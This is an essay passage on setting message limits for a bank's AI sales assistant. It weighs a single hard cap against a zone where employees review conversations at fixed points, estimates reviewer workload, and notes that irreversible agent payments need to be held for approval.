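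The bank can partly answer this objection by making the limit only a maximum. The assistant must stop by message 16, but a reviewer can stop it at message 4 if the customer is distressed. Letting the assistant continue past message 16 is more dangerous, because the sales department will always find a case that seems to deserve an exception. US courts can pause or extend the filing period for reasons of fairness, but the Supreme Court wants them to do so sparingly, and not "out of a vague sympathy for particular litigants".

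### A zone in which a person decides

The operator could instead set two limits and have a person decide the cases that fall between them. The assistant could send up to 10 messages without review, and never more than 40 in total. After messages 10, 20 and 30, an employee would read the whole conversation and decide whether the assistant may send up to 10 more. Software would decide the clear cases, leaving the borderline ones to somebody who can consider the customer's circumstances and explain the decision to her.

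Asking the employee before every message from 11 to 40 would bring back the tolerance problem and approval fatigue, so three fixed reviews are better. If nobody answers a request, the assistant should wait, since a delayed sales message does little harm.

Two limits are no less arbitrary than one, since review could as easily begin after message 11 as after message 10, but the exact position of the lower limit matters less. If review begins one message later, the customer receives one more mild message before a person looks at the conversation. With a single limit, the same difference decides whether the assistant may continue at all. The upper limit matters more, but the assistant reaches it only after a person has approved the conversation three times.

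Inside the zone, customers face the same problem as Endicott's defendants, because two employees may decide the same situation differently. The bank can reduce this by having employees write down their reasons and read earlier decisions, as judges do, and by sometimes giving two employees the same conversation to see how often they disagree. Some disagreement will remain, but it may be more acceptable than an equally arbitrary cut-off by software, because the customer can challenge an employee's reasons for a wrong decision.

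The width of the zone also depends on how many reviewers the bank can spare. Suppose it has a million sales conversations a year, 2% of them reach the first review, and each review takes five minutes. The first reviews alone would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. If review began after five messages and 10% of conversations got that far, the first reviews would take about 8,300 hours. A bank with one reviewer for that workload would get hurried approvals, and would be better off with a single limit that it enforces.

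When an agent can make an irreversible payment in seconds, a person can decide whether it goes through only if the system holds it for approval. That delay is reasonable for a large transfer, but not for thousands of small purchases an hour. For those, the operator has to rely on an exact limit and have people review and change it between runs.
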